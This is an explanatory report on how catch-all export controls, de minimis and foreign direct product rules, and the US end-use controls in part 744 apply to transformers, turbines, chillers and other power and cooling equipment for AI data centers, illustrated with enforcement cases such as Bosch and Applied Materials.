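# Catch-all export controls on power and cooling equipment for AI data centers

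## Controls by list, controls by purpose, and what an AI data center is built from

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government license before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Most of them apply to lists of sensitive items. A catch-all control requires a license for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user. Governments wrote the early catch-alls to keep ordinary industrial goods out of nuclear, chemical and missile programs.

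Large AI data centers may give this old tool a new use. The United States already licenses exports of the most advanced AI chips. Those chips can't run without power and cooling equipment, such as transformers, gas turbines, switchgear and chillers. Most of this equipment is ordinary machinery that hospitals, factories and towns also use. A catch-all control could in principle require a license for such equipment when it is bound for an unauthorized cluster, meaning a large group of AI chips that lacks a permission required by a national rule or international agreement. Whether existing law already requires such a license depends on how catch-alls work and what the equipment is.

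### What a list misses

The main American list is the Commerce Control List, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. To determine whether a sale needs a license, an exporter finds the entry that fits the product and checks it against the destination country. Many entries name a class of machine and set thresholds of speed, precision or size, and a product that falls short of the thresholds is outside the entry. Supplier countries agree on many of the entries in bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The EU's equivalent list is Annex I of its Dual-Use Regulation.

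An exporter can settle most of this from a data sheet, without judging the customer. This makes a list easy to apply, but it also means that unlisted goods can go to dangerous buyers. Filament-winding machines, for example, wind resin-soaked fiber around a rotating form to make light, strong tubes and tanks. Pipe makers use them, but they can also make parts for the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports*, Cocom, the Western allies' Cold War export control committee, was expected in early 1991 to drop these machines from its list. An exporter with only that list to go by could then have sold one to a centrifuge workshop as freely as to a pipe factory. The Nuclear Suppliers Group put winding machines on its own list in 1992, which closed the gap for machines above the new entry's thresholds but not for anything else a centrifuge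 workshop might buy.

Most trade is in goods that are not on a control list. *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), by a Commerce Department export control analyst, reported that over 95 percent of US exports were then off the Commerce Control List. The United States calls such goods EAR99, which means they fall under the EAR but no entry on the list covers them.

### How purpose became a ground for control

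The United States first applied catch-all controls to nuclear end uses in the early 1980s. Two opposing developments led it to broaden them. As the Cold War ended, the government removed large numbers of goods from its control lists, and the licenses it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to under 13,000 in 1999. But around the time of the Gulf War, according to Nilsson, American officials discovered that Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons. In December 1990, the first Bush administration announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which extended the license requirement from nuclear projects to exports that might contribute to missiles or to chemical and biological weapons. It also set penalties for Americans who knowingly helped such projects.

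Germany adopted the same idea after scandals over its exports. German companies had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, which became public around the start of 1989, and German firms were then found to be among Iraq's suppliers too. Much of what they had sold was ordinary chemical-plant and workshop equipment. Over the next few years, the German government tightened its foreign trade law several times, and it began requiring a license for unlisted goods that the exporter knew were going to a weapons project in certain countries. The first EU regulation on dual-use exports, in December 1994, gave the member states a common catch-all. National authorities could require a license by telling an exporter that unlisted goods might be used for weapons of mass destruction or missiles. An exporter who already knew this had to tell the authorities, who then decided whether to require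 a license.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, obliges every state to maintain effective export controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including controls on end users. It pushed many countries toward catch-all controls but did not explicitly require them. The resolution never uses the term "catch-all", and it defines the "related materials" that states must control by reference to treaties, supplier arrangements and national lists.

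### The parts of a catch-all

These laws differ in wording and reach, but they share a structure. Suppose a manufacturer has an order for ordinary industrial pumps.

A catch-all control can cover almost any item, since its purpose is to cover what the lists leave out. But US catch-alls on goods generally reach only items "subject to the EAR", which means items within US export jurisdiction because of where they are, where they were made, or the American content or technology behind them. The rule must also name a purpose, such as use in a chemical weapons plant, or a user, and a general sense that the buyer is unfriendly does not meet this requirement.

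The license requirement can be triggered by the exporter's own knowledge, which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, or by an inform letter, in which the government tells a company that specified exports need a license. Nilsson traces the American practice to complaints from exporters, who said they couldn't tell which customers worried the government. The US government also publishes the names of some companies on BIS's Entity List. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that an unlicensed sale of a covered item to a listed company is a violation whether or not the seller knew.

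The government then decides whether to grant a license. In the United States, the Commerce Department refers the application to other agencies, most often Defense, Energy and State. They consider, among other things, whether the item suits its stated use, how much it could contribute to a weapons program, and how likely it is to end up somewhere else. The pump order might well be approved. But if any of the earlier parts is missing, this review never happens, and a catch-all for data center equipment could fail at each of them.

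### From the grid to the chips

Data center operators measure a site by its IT load, the maximum power of its servers and network equipment, but the whole site draws more. Siemens (2026), which makes electrical equipment, published a reference design for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems with 100 megawatts of IT load and 136 megawatts of total capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI sites, estimates that sites need 20 to 50 percent more power than their IT load, mostly for cooling. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts the power for 20,840 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 25.9 megawatts. At that rate, 100 megawatts would run about 80,000 of them.

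Power reaches a large site at high voltage because the loss in a wire rises with the square of the current. Carrying the same power at 33 kilovolts instead of 230 takes about seven times the current and wastes nearly fifty times as much energy in the same wire. At the edge of the site, a high-voltage transformer steps the voltage down. It is a simple machine in which alternating current in one copper coil makes a changing magnetic field that drives a current in a second coil. The ratio of turns between the coils sets the new voltage. Typical units handle 50 to 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), and one MVA of capacity typically delivers about 0.95 megawatts of usable power. Two 80 MVA units would carry a 136-megawatt site, and a third would provide backup if one failed. Manufacturers generally build them to suit a particular transmission line, and in 2024 delivery took over a year.

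A power company with many other customers, rather than the data center, may buy the substation transformer, the largest single machine in the chain. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note that an operator may pay the local utility to build the substation, and the Siemens design begins at a 34.5-kilovolt utility connection, downstream of any such transformer.

Medium-voltage switchgear, steel enclosures full of circuit breakers, meters and switches, divides the power and sends it toward the server halls. Smaller transformers beside each hall reduce the voltage to about 415 volts. Each transformer has a diesel generator next to it, typically of 2 to 3 megawatts, with an engine about as powerful as a locomotive's. A generator takes around a minute to start, so an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with power electronics, keeps the servers running until then.

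Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a Microsoft building with an estimated 48 megawatts of IT load in five halls, each with four transformers, four generators and, on their assumptions, eight UPS systems. Scaled up to 100 megawatts, that makes about 42 transformers, 42 generators and 83 UPS systems. Dividing the Siemens total of 136 megawatts by the usual transformer size of 2.5 to 3 MVA gives about 45 to 54 transformers, and converting megawatts to MVA adds two or three more. A site of this size therefore probably has between 40 and 60 transformers.

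Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Nvidia's GB200 systems use up to 130 kilowatts a rack, so they need liquid cooling at the chip. Coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a separate water loop, and outdoor equipment then releases the heat into the air. Aerial images of OpenAI and Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, show this equipment as a row of rectangular units with 24 fans each. Epoch AI's *Methodology* identifies them as air-cooled chillers, which are in effect very large refrigerators. A big air-cooled chiller removes roughly one to two megawatts of heat, so 100 megawatts would take 50 to 100 of them. That estimate is rougher than the electrical ones, and some liquid-cooled designs run their water warm enough to replace chillers with plain radiators and fans for much of the year.

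Sites that cannot get grid power in time generate their own from gas. Solar Turbines' *Bridge Power for Data Centers* (2025), a case study by the manufacturer, describes a campus in Ireland with 124 megawatts of IT load that installed ten mid-sized turbines after its utility offered no new connection before 2028. A 200-megawatt plant in Ohio that will supply only a Meta data center needs more machines for its size because it has no grid backup. Permit documents cited by Cleanview show 15 turbines of three models and 15 piston engines. At that ratio, a 136-megawatt site would need about 20 machines. Here too, the equipment's buyer is not the data center company. Power Magazine's *New 200-MW Gas-Fired Plant in Ohio Will Power Meta Data Center* reports that a subsidiary of the pipeline company Williams will build and run the plant. The power will go to a Meta affiliate with a different name.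 Many companies also make this equipment. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 22 manufacturers in 2026 with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier.

| Equipment | What it does | Typical unit | Rough number for 100 MW of IT load |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-voltage transformer | Steps grid power down to medium voltage | 50–100 MVA | 2, or 3 with a spare |
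| Medium-voltage switchgear | Divides, meters and protects the supply | Factory-built enclosures | Depends on layout |
| Medium-voltage transformer | Steps power down to about 415 volts | 2.5–3 MVA | 40–60 |
| Diesel generator | Takes over when the grid fails | 2–3 MW | 40–70 |
| Low-voltage switchboard | Feeds one block of servers | 4,000–5,000 amps | About 40 |
| UPS and batteries | Covers the gap before generators start | 5–10 minutes of storage | About 80 |
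| Chiller | Removes heat from the water loop | 1–2 MW of heat | 50–100 |
| Gas turbine or engine | Replaces or supplements the grid | 0.5–20 MW | About 20 if fully off-grid |

Little in this table is specific to AI. Designers size each block of servers to fit standard transformers and generators, which are cheap and easy to get because many industries buy them. A list entry for 3 MVA transformers would therefore cover many factories as well as data centers. Liquid cooling for very dense racks comes closest to being an exception, since few buyers outside AI and scientific computing need it. For the other equipment, a worrying sale differs from a routine one almost only in its purpose, and catch-all controls exist to cover such cases.

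### Orders A and B

Two hypothetical orders can be used to compare one body of law with another. Both are for the same equipment, with no chips included: the transformers, switchgear, generators, UPS systems, chillers and liquid-cooling plant for a data center with 100 megawatts of IT load, plus gas turbines to power it until the grid connection is ready.

**Order A** is for a Chinese company's data center in China.

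**Order B** is for a data center in Malaysia whose operator will lease it to a company headquartered in China.

Order B resembles real cases. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, some of them in Malaysia (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). It is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In such a case, the equipment seller sees a Malaysian delivery address and quite possibly a Malaysian customer, while the Chinese tenant has a contract with that customer rather than with the seller.

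### What "unauthorized" can mean

Whether a cluster is unauthorized depends on which rules it is judged by. The data center in Order A may have every permit Chinese law requires and still be unauthorized under American rules.

The clearest case is a cluster whose chips crossed a border without the export license they needed. Chinese-made chips can also lack a required license. BIS advised in May 2025 that some advanced chips sold in China had probably needed a US license at the design or production stage, and that even using them could break US law. But a cluster in China can also be authorized, because early in 2026 BIS moved from refusing licenses for certain AI chips to reviewing applications case by case.

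Since November 19, 2026, a cluster can also be unauthorized because of whom it serves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for advanced chips when the exporter knows they will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the EAR's list of arms-embargoed destinations and includes China. Data centers that were already providing such service have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The data center in Order B could therefore be lawful in December and unauthorized by spring, even with the same equipment in place. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, so the data center's status also depends on its tenant's business.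 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

In practice, an "unauthorized" cluster is currently one that lacks a permission under national law, and most of the relevant law is American. No treaty in force caps computing power or requires states to declare large sites, but a future one might, and a cluster could then be unauthorized under it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one way to verify "future AI-focused agreements", and a rule on equipment exports could also support such an agreement.

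### Has any government done this?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly known case of a government applying a catch-all control to power or cooling equipment because it was bound for an AI cluster.

The nearest precedent concerns Nvidia's H20 chip, which the company had designed to stay under the performance thresholds on the control list. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that H20 exports violated restrictions on supercomputer end uses, according to an editor's note in the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. The government was using a purpose-based control, applied by notice to one company, to restrict a product that the list's main chip entry did not cover. Applying such a control to an electrical transformer would be a much larger step, because the H20 would do the computing itself, while a transformer would only supply power.

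The November 2026 rule covers advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. These are all listed items, so the rule is an end-use control but not a catch-all in the sense used here. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used broader wording in a May 2025 policy statement, which warned that catch-alls may apply to chips "and commodities subject to the EAR" supplied to data centers that train AI models for military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses. "Commodities" could include a chiller. But the statement is about items that the data center will use to conduct the training, and BIS has not publicly extended it to the building's power and cooling equipment.

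BIS mentions power and cooling in its guidance only as evidence about chip sales. It tells chip sellers to be suspicious of a data center that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run the chips it has ordered, and to look harder at sites of 10 megawatts or more. In *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear*, Hendel and Desrochers (2026) reported in August that Washington was considering a ban on imports of Chinese data center gear, rather than on exports.

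Inform letters are usually known only to the government and the company that receives them, so a turbine or transformer maker could already have one.

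## Whose law covers a given transformer, turbine or chiller

Hardly any power and cooling equipment appears on a control list, so it is quick to classify, but working out whose export law applies takes longer. A 100-megawatt data center may use equipment from factories in half a dozen countries. US law applies to some of that equipment wherever it is in the world, but never to the rest.

### What the lists cover

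Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a five-character code. The EU uses the same codes in Annex I for the entries it shares with the United States, so 3A225 covers the same kind of machine in both. Codes with 99 after the letter, such as 2A994, are mostly American additions that are not in Annex I. Most of them require a license only for a few heavily sanctioned countries, which do not include China or Malaysia.

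| Equipment | US classification, if subject to the EAR | EU Annex I |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, switchgear, switchboards | EAR99 | Unlisted |
| UPS systems | Usually EAR99 | Unlisted |
| Diesel generators | EAR99, or 2A994 if "portable" | Unlisted |
| Gas turbines for power generation | Usually EAR99; 9A991 is possible for some | Unlisted |
| Chillers | EAR99 | Unlisted |
| Industrial pumps, stainless steel piping | Often 2B999 | Generally unlisted |
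| Cold plates and other cooling inside the server | Depends on the design | Generally unlisted |
| High-frequency motor drives | 3A225 above its thresholds | 3A225 |

The American control list has a low-level entry for generators, 2A994. According to Base, a website that republishes the list, the entry covers portable electric generators and their specially designed parts, and anti-terrorism is the only reason for control. "Portable" is ambiguous. A 3-megawatt diesel set on a concrete pad seems to fall outside the entry, but the same engine on a trailer may fall inside it. The ambiguity doesn't affect list-based licensing for Orders A and B, because the entry does not require a license for either country.

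The main turbine entry, 9A001, covers aircraft engines and excludes power-station turbines. The Export Administration Regulations' *Category 9* (2001) already limited it to "aero gas turbine engines" with particular technologies. Classification is less certain for aeroderivative turbines, which are ground generators built around the core of an aircraft engine. Some of their parts may be similar enough to the aircraft versions to fall under 9A991, the low-level entry for other aircraft and aircraft engines.

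Most of this equipment is unlisted, and frequency changers are the clearest exception. They convert grid power at 50 or 60 hertz into alternating current at another frequency, which sets the speed of a motor. Gas centrifuges need high frequencies, so nuclear suppliers control these devices. The entry in Base's *ECCN 3A225* starts at 600 hertz and only 40 volt-amperes of output, about what an old light bulb draws, so frequency nearly always determines whether a device is covered. The inverters in a UPS put out 50 or 60 hertz, far below the threshold. But a two-pole motor at 600 hertz turns at 36,000 revolutions a minute, and the compressors in some compact chillers with magnetic bearings run about that fast. A company that sells those chillers has reason to check the drive against the entry, especially when it ships one as a spare part.

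The US list also has residual entries, marked "n.e.s." for "not elsewhere specified". The Department of Energy (2025) calls these entries catch-alls, in a different sense from a catch-all control, because goods of the types they list are never classified as EAR99. One such entry, 2B999, includes stainless steel piping and industrial pumps with motors of five horsepower or more, both of which liquid-cooled data centers use. Although the entry's license requirement concerns North Korea, the classification can still matter because some US end-use rules apply to particular low-level entries but not to EAR99 goods.

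Cold plates are harder to classify, because a part specially designed for a listed computer can itself be listed. A careful seller would ask BIS to classify them. With that possible exception, the lists alone would require a license for little in either order beyond an occasional drive or sensor.

### US-origin goods, wherever they are

A German transformer with no American connection is outside the EAR altogether, however alarming its destination.

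BIS's *Part 734* applies the EAR to everything physically in the United States, including goods in transit between foreign countries, and to every US-origin item, wherever it is. A turbine built in San Diego therefore remains subject to the EAR in a Singapore warehouse, no matter how many times it has been resold. An item subject to the EAR needs a license only if another part of the regulations requires one.

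The closest precedent for data center equipment involved goods already in China. Exyte, a German engineering company that designs chip factories and data centers, was working on a factory in Beijing for SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. In 2021 and 2022, Exyte's Chinese subsidiary had local suppliers deliver 884 items to the site. Nearly all were flowmeters and pressure transmitters, and six were voltage sag protectors, which shield machinery from brief dips in the power supply. All the items were EAR99 and cost about $2.85 million in total. But SMIC's Beijing company was on the Entity List, so each transfer needed a US license, even between a Chinese distributor and a Chinese customer. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, the subsidiary had not realized this. Exyte reported the transfers itself and paid $1.5 million.

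BIS could act on the customer's name alone, without showing that a voltage sag protector helps to make chips. It could have done the same if the customer had been a data center.

### American parts in a foreign machine

A machine made abroad can come under the EAR because of the American parts inside it. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made item going to most destinations, including China and Malaysia, is subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. For a few embargoed countries, such as Cuba, the threshold is 10 percent.

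Under Supplement No. 2 to part 734, an American component counts as "controlled" only if it would need a license to go to the same country on its own. In deciding this, exporters must ignore part 744 of the EAR, which contains the end-use and end-user rules, including the Entity List. CustomsMobile, which republishes the regulations, showed the same wording in late August 2026.

An American part that needs a license only because of its buyer or purpose therefore counts as zero. Suppose a Swedish factory builds a gas turbine generator set for Order A and sells it for $20 million. The figures are invented, but the calculation follows the rule.

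| Part of the generator set | Origin | Value | License for China, leaving out part 744? | Controlled US content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casing, rotor and combustor | Sweden | $7.0 million | Not US content | $0 |
| Generator | US | $3.0 million | No (EAR99) | $0 |
| Blades and vanes | US | $2.5 million | No (EAR99) | $0 |
| Fuel system | US | $1.3 million | No (EAR99) | $0 |
| Control system | US | $1.0 million | No (EAR99) | $0 |
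| Pressure sensors | US | $0.2 million | Yes (listed for nuclear reasons) | $0.2 million |
| Other parts, assembly and margin | Europe | $5.0 million | Not US content | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$20.0 million** | | **$0.2 million, or 1 percent** |

American parts account for 40 percent of the turbine's price, but only parts worth 1 percent of the price count, so the turbine is outside the EAR. The calculation leaves out license requirements in part 744. If it included them, and one of them applied to American parts going to this data center, the total would be 40 percent and the EAR would cover the turbine. Because it leaves them out, a new catch-all for unauthorized clusters would not cover the turbine if it were placed in part 744 with the existing ones. Putting the buyer on the Entity List would not change the percentage either.

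The result would be different for a sale to Cuba. The embargo on Cuba is in part 746, which does count, and it requires a license for EAR99 goods. The whole $8 million would therefore count, putting the turbine far over the 10 percent threshold. The distinction is practical because it lets a manufacturer calculate its American content once for each country, without investigating every customer.

Manufacturers can often reduce the figure further. *United States Re-export Jurisdiction Clarified for Non-U.S. Products* (*Global Trade and Customs Journal*) discusses a BIS advisory opinion that lets a foreign manufacturer disregard American content that other companies have already built into foreign components. If the Swedish factory bought a German generator with American bearings, it would not have to count the bearings.

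Under the rule, an American part is "incorporated" only if the machine needs it to function, the manufacturer customarily sells it with the machine, and the two ship together. A US-made generator ordered separately is still a US-origin item, as is a replacement blade sent two years later. American control software also stays under US jurisdiction when it ships apart from the machine, as an update might. The United States could therefore lose jurisdiction over a turbine but keep it over some of the spare parts and software the turbine needs to run.

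Certain gas turbine technology, including know-how for advanced turbine blades, has no *de minimis* threshold, so foreign drawings that use the American technology remain subject to the EAR. But Supplement No. 2 does not treat technology used to design or produce a machine as part of that machine, so the finished turbine can fall outside the EAR even if its drawings are covered.

### Finishing an American machine abroad

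An American manufacturer might hope to get the same result by moving final assembly to another country. Applied Materials, a California company that makes chip manufacturing equipment, did this with ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. It built the core modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and before the move had been shipping them straight to SMIC.

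In spring 2020 the company began planning to finish SMIC's machines in South Korea. That September BIS sent it an inform letter about SMIC, and the next day a manager told staff that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December. The first machine shipped by the new route in March 2021, and over the next 15 months 54 machines went to SMIC that way without a license.

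The company's trade staff believed that the Korean work had "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product. They drew up a checklist that gave heavy weight to labor hours and, when a shipment passed it, overrode the company's automatic block on SMIC orders. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) explains that substantial transformation is a customs test that is not in the EAR. Production had started in Massachusetts, and nearly all the parts needed to finish the machines had shipped from there. Assembly and testing in Korea did not make the machines foreign, so the *de minimis* calculation did not apply.

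Applied Materials paid about $252 million. That was twice the value of the shipments and the most the statute allows, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

An American chiller company that sent kits of parts to Malaysia for final assembly would be in much the same position. The Swedish turbine is different because its production starts in Sweden and most of its value is European. The line between the two is unclear, because BIS relied on the Korean work using "little or no" foreign-origin content from outside the United States and didn't say how much would have been enough to change the result. Foreign parts can stay outside the EAR even in a case like this. BIS accepted that the outer enclosure and loading system each implanter needed, which came from Asia by way of Singapore, were not subject to the EAR.

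### German sensors and American tools

A foreign direct product rule gives the United States jurisdiction over a foreign item because of the technology or machinery that produced it, even if the item contains nothing American. Most of the dozen or so rules of this kind do not cover transformers, because they apply only to products on a control list, such as advanced chips, satellites or military goods.

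Some foreign direct product rules also cover unlisted products, including two that depend on footnotes in the Entity List. Footnote 1 marks Huawei and its affiliates, and footnote 4 marks mainly Chinese organizations involved in supercomputing and advanced chips. When a marked organization is the buyer or end user, an unlisted foreign product can be subject to the EAR. The product must be made directly from American technology in certain control list entries for electronics, computing and telecommunications, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made directly from such technology.

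Bosch, the German engineering group, sold Huawei motion and pressure sensors for phones and cars. The sensors were EAR99 and made in Germany. For most models, Bosch grew layers of silicon on machines from a non-American supplier, but those machines were products of listed American technology. For two other models, an outside manufacturer made a custom chip on similar equipment. Bosch also sold Huawei automotive security software, which it had tested on microcontrollers designed with American technology. BIS treated the microcontrollers as essential production equipment too, because its definition of production includes testing and quality assurance.

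BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) traces most of the sensor violations to one email. In August 2020 a compliance employee in Germany told managers that the new rule would not affect products with less than 25 percent US content, as long as that content did not fall under certain control list entries. The employee had confused the *de minimis* rule, which concerns a product's parts, with the direct product rule, which concerns how it is made. Several suppliers warned Bosch that products made with their equipment or services might need a license for Huawei, but managers relied on the email until 2024. By then Bosch had sold Huawei about $72 million in sensors and software. It disclosed the sales voluntarily and paid about $36 million, half the value of the sales.

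For power and cooling equipment, the most worrying implication of the Bosch case concerns test instruments. A transformer factory winds copper, stacks steel and dries insulation, mostly with machinery unrelated to the electronics entries. But it also tests every large unit with digital instruments. If one of those instruments is the direct product of listed American technology, BIS's reading in the Bosch case could bring a wholly European transformer under the EAR when Huawei is the buyer. BIS does not appear to have publicly brought such a case.

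Most of this equipment, including switchgear, UPS systems and chillers, also has electronic controls that contain chips, and many of the world's chip factories use American tools. Two other direct product rules, both for chipmaking equipment, explicitly cover a machine because it contains a chip made with such tools. The footnote 1 and 4 rules lack that language, which suggests that a standard microcontroller doesn't bring a whole chiller under US jurisdiction. The custom chips in Bosch's sensors did bring the sensors under US jurisdiction, however, because BIS considered the chips' manufacture part of Bosch's own production process. The same reasoning may apply to a turbine maker that commissions its own control chip.

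The rule is clearer for the chip's seller. If the seller knows the chip will go into equipment Huawei has ordered, the chip can be subject to the EAR even when the equipment isn't. BIS could therefore pressure a European chiller company through its suppliers.

Another direct product rule covers "supercomputers" in China or Macau, regardless of who owns them. It gives BIS jurisdiction over foreign products made with the same American technologies if they will be used in installing, operating or maintaining a supercomputer. A cooling unit might fit that description, but a separate rule determines which of these items need a license. The supercomputer rule does not cover Order B, because the data center is in Malaysia.

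A manufacturer needs two sets of records to apply these rules. A bill of materials, with the US classification of each American part, settles the *de minimis* question. The direct product rules require an inventory of the machines and test instruments used to make each product, including those of key contractors. Bosch had processes for the bill of materials and tried to answer both questions with it. Few transformer or chiller companies have had reason to keep an inventory of the equipment behind their products.

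### Where the factories are

Which law applies to a unit depends on where it was built, what went into it, and which border it will cross. The manufacturer's nationality is a poor guide. Baker Hughes is American but builds gas turbines in Florence. Trane and Johnson Controls have their legal seats in Ireland and make many of their chillers in the United States.

| Equipment | Main makers outside China | Where they build | Main Chinese makers |
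|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | US, France, Germany, Japan | Dongfang Electric, Shanghai Electric, Harbin Electric |
| Smaller gas turbines | Solar Turbines, Siemens Energy, Baker Hughes, Kawasaki | US, Sweden, UK, Italy, Japan | Dongfang Electric and aircraft engine companies |
| Large transformers | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova, Hyosung, HD Hyundai Electric | EU, South Korea, North America, Brazil, China | TBEA, China XD, Baoding Tianwei |
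| Large chillers | Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls, Daikin | US, EU, Japan, China and elsewhere | Midea, Gree, Haier |

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi together clearly take well over half of the world's orders for large gas turbines. Their exact shares are hard to establish, because the order counts that analysts quote come from subscription databases and use different definitions of "large". Acting together, the United States, the EU and Japan could cover most of this market. The United States could not do so alone, because Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi can build turbines outside the EAR, and so can GE Vernova's French factory if its controlled American content stays low enough.

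Chinese companies have long built their biggest turbines with technology from these manufacturers and from Italy's Ansaldo, but they are becoming less dependent on it. Dongfang put a 50-megawatt turbine of its own design into commercial service in 2023. Three of those would carry the 136-megawatt load of Order A, with no spare turbine.

China is the largest producer of transformers. Industry estimates commonly put its share of world manufacturing capacity above half, although much of the output goes to its own grid. Its exports are growing even to countries that distrust it. Ben Boucher, a supply chain analyst at the research firm Wood Mackenzie, told Latitude Media that American imports of large Chinese transformers had quadrupled since 2023, and he linked the rise to data center demand. Reliable estimates of world share are scarcer for megawatt-scale chillers, and China's dominance in household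 air conditioners is a poor guide to its share of them. Chinese manufacturers do make large chillers, though, and several foreign brands also build theirs in China.

EU export law applies to goods leaving the EU, whoever made them, but unlike the EAR, it generally doesn't apply once they have left. The EU's catch-all, Article 4 of the Dual-Use Regulation, would apply to the Swedish turbine when it leaves the EU. An American-built turbine leaving Rotterdam for Malaysia would come under both systems, and a license from one authority would not excuse the seller from the other's requirements. Japan, South Korea and China have catch-alls of their own.

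The buyer in Order A could avoid most of these laws by choosing Chinese transformers, switchgear and chillers. Its turbines would be more likely to fall under them, and where the turbines are made could matter more than their brand. The buyer in Order B could use the same Chinese suppliers, and equipment shipped directly from a Chinese factory to Malaysia would usually come under Chinese export law alone. A US direct product rule might still apply if Huawei were the tenant, but only if a tenant counts as the end user of its landlord's chiller.

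## The end uses and end users that US rules name

An American-made chiller remains subject to the EAR wherever it goes, but it is classified as EAR99, so a seller can usually send it to China or Malaysia without a license. Most of the cases where it does need one fall under part 744 of the EAR, which contains BIS's end-use and end-user controls. Each control covers a particular purpose or type of customer, and several apply to any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items.

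No control in part 744 covers power and cooling equipment solely because it will serve an AI data center, even an unauthorized one. BIS's controls on supercomputers and data centers apply only to chips, computers and closely related items. Broader controls would cover a transformer, but only for certain customers, such as a weapons program, a military intelligence agency, an advanced chip factory or a company on the Entity List.

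The table assumes that BIS has not sent the seller an inform letter and, except in the row for section 744.6, that the equipment is subject to the EAR.

| EAR section | Purpose or customer | Items covered | Where | Order A (China) | Order B (Malaysia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2–744.4 | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons; missiles | Any item subject to the EAR | Most or all countries, depending on the weapon | Only if the site supports such a program | Only if the site supports such a program |
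| 744.6 | US persons' support for those weapons, military intelligence or advanced chip factories | Services, and items outside the EAR | Depends on the purpose | Only for weapons or military intelligence | Only for weapons or military intelligence |
| 744.11 | Organizations and addresses on the Entity List | Set by each entry; often any item subject to the EAR | Worldwide | Yes, if the company is listed | Yes, if the operator is listed; unclear if only the tenant is |
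| 744.21 | Military end uses and end users | For China, certain low-level listed items | China and six other countries, plus named users elsewhere | Some pumps, piping and turbines, if the buyer is a military end user | Unlikely |
| 744.22 | Military intelligence | Any item subject to the EAR | China, Russia and several others, plus named users elsewhere | Only if the site serves military intelligence | Only if the site serves military intelligence |
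| 744.23, supercomputers | Supercomputers | Specified chips, computers and components | Country Group D:5 and Macau | No, except perhaps control computers | No |
| 744.23, chip factories | Factories making advanced chips | Any item subject to the EAR | Country Group D:5 and Macau | No | No |
| 744.24 | Data centers supplying significant computing power to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau | Advanced chips and servers, with related software and technology | Worldwide | No | No |

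### Weapons programs and military intelligence

Some of the weapons controls in sections 744.2 to 744.4 grew out of the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. Under BIS's *General provisions* for part 744, they apply to items subject to the EAR in general, not just to a narrower list. The nuclear control covers items that a customer will use "indirectly" in work on nuclear explosives. A weapons laboratory can't run warhead simulations on a large computer without cooling it, so an American chiller for such a computer in China would very probably need a license.

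A commercial AI cluster is a harder case because its models might be able to help a weapons designer. But these controls depend on how the customer will use the item, not on how it could be used. An exporter therefore does not need a license merely because it knows that a 100-megawatt cluster can train powerful models.

Section 744.22, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, also applies to any item subject to the EAR. It requires a license if the exporter knows that the item is intended, even in part, for a military-intelligence end use or end user. The definition of an end use is narrow because it depends on equipment from the US military control lists, which don't include racks of commercial AI servers. The definition of an end user is broader and, in China, includes any intelligence or reconnaissance organization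 of the armed forces. The section names the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department as an example.

Suppose the bureau reserved a tenth of the computing power in Order A's data center. An American chiller would cool the bureau's servers along with everyone else's, and a seller who knew about the reservation would struggle to argue that no part of the chiller was for the bureau. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, meaning it expects to refuse them. The control could also apply to Order B, because a Chinese intelligence agency is the same end user even when its servers are in Malaysia.

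BIS's May 2025 policy statement on AI training created no new license requirement. It described three situations in which the existing controls might already require a license:

- A company exports advanced chips or other commodities to a data center provider.
- A provider puts chips or other commodities that it already has to a new use.
- An American person or company provides a service that may assist the training.

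In each situation, the company or person must know that the training is for a party headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. They must also know that the resulting model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so knowing only that a tenant is Chinese is not enough.

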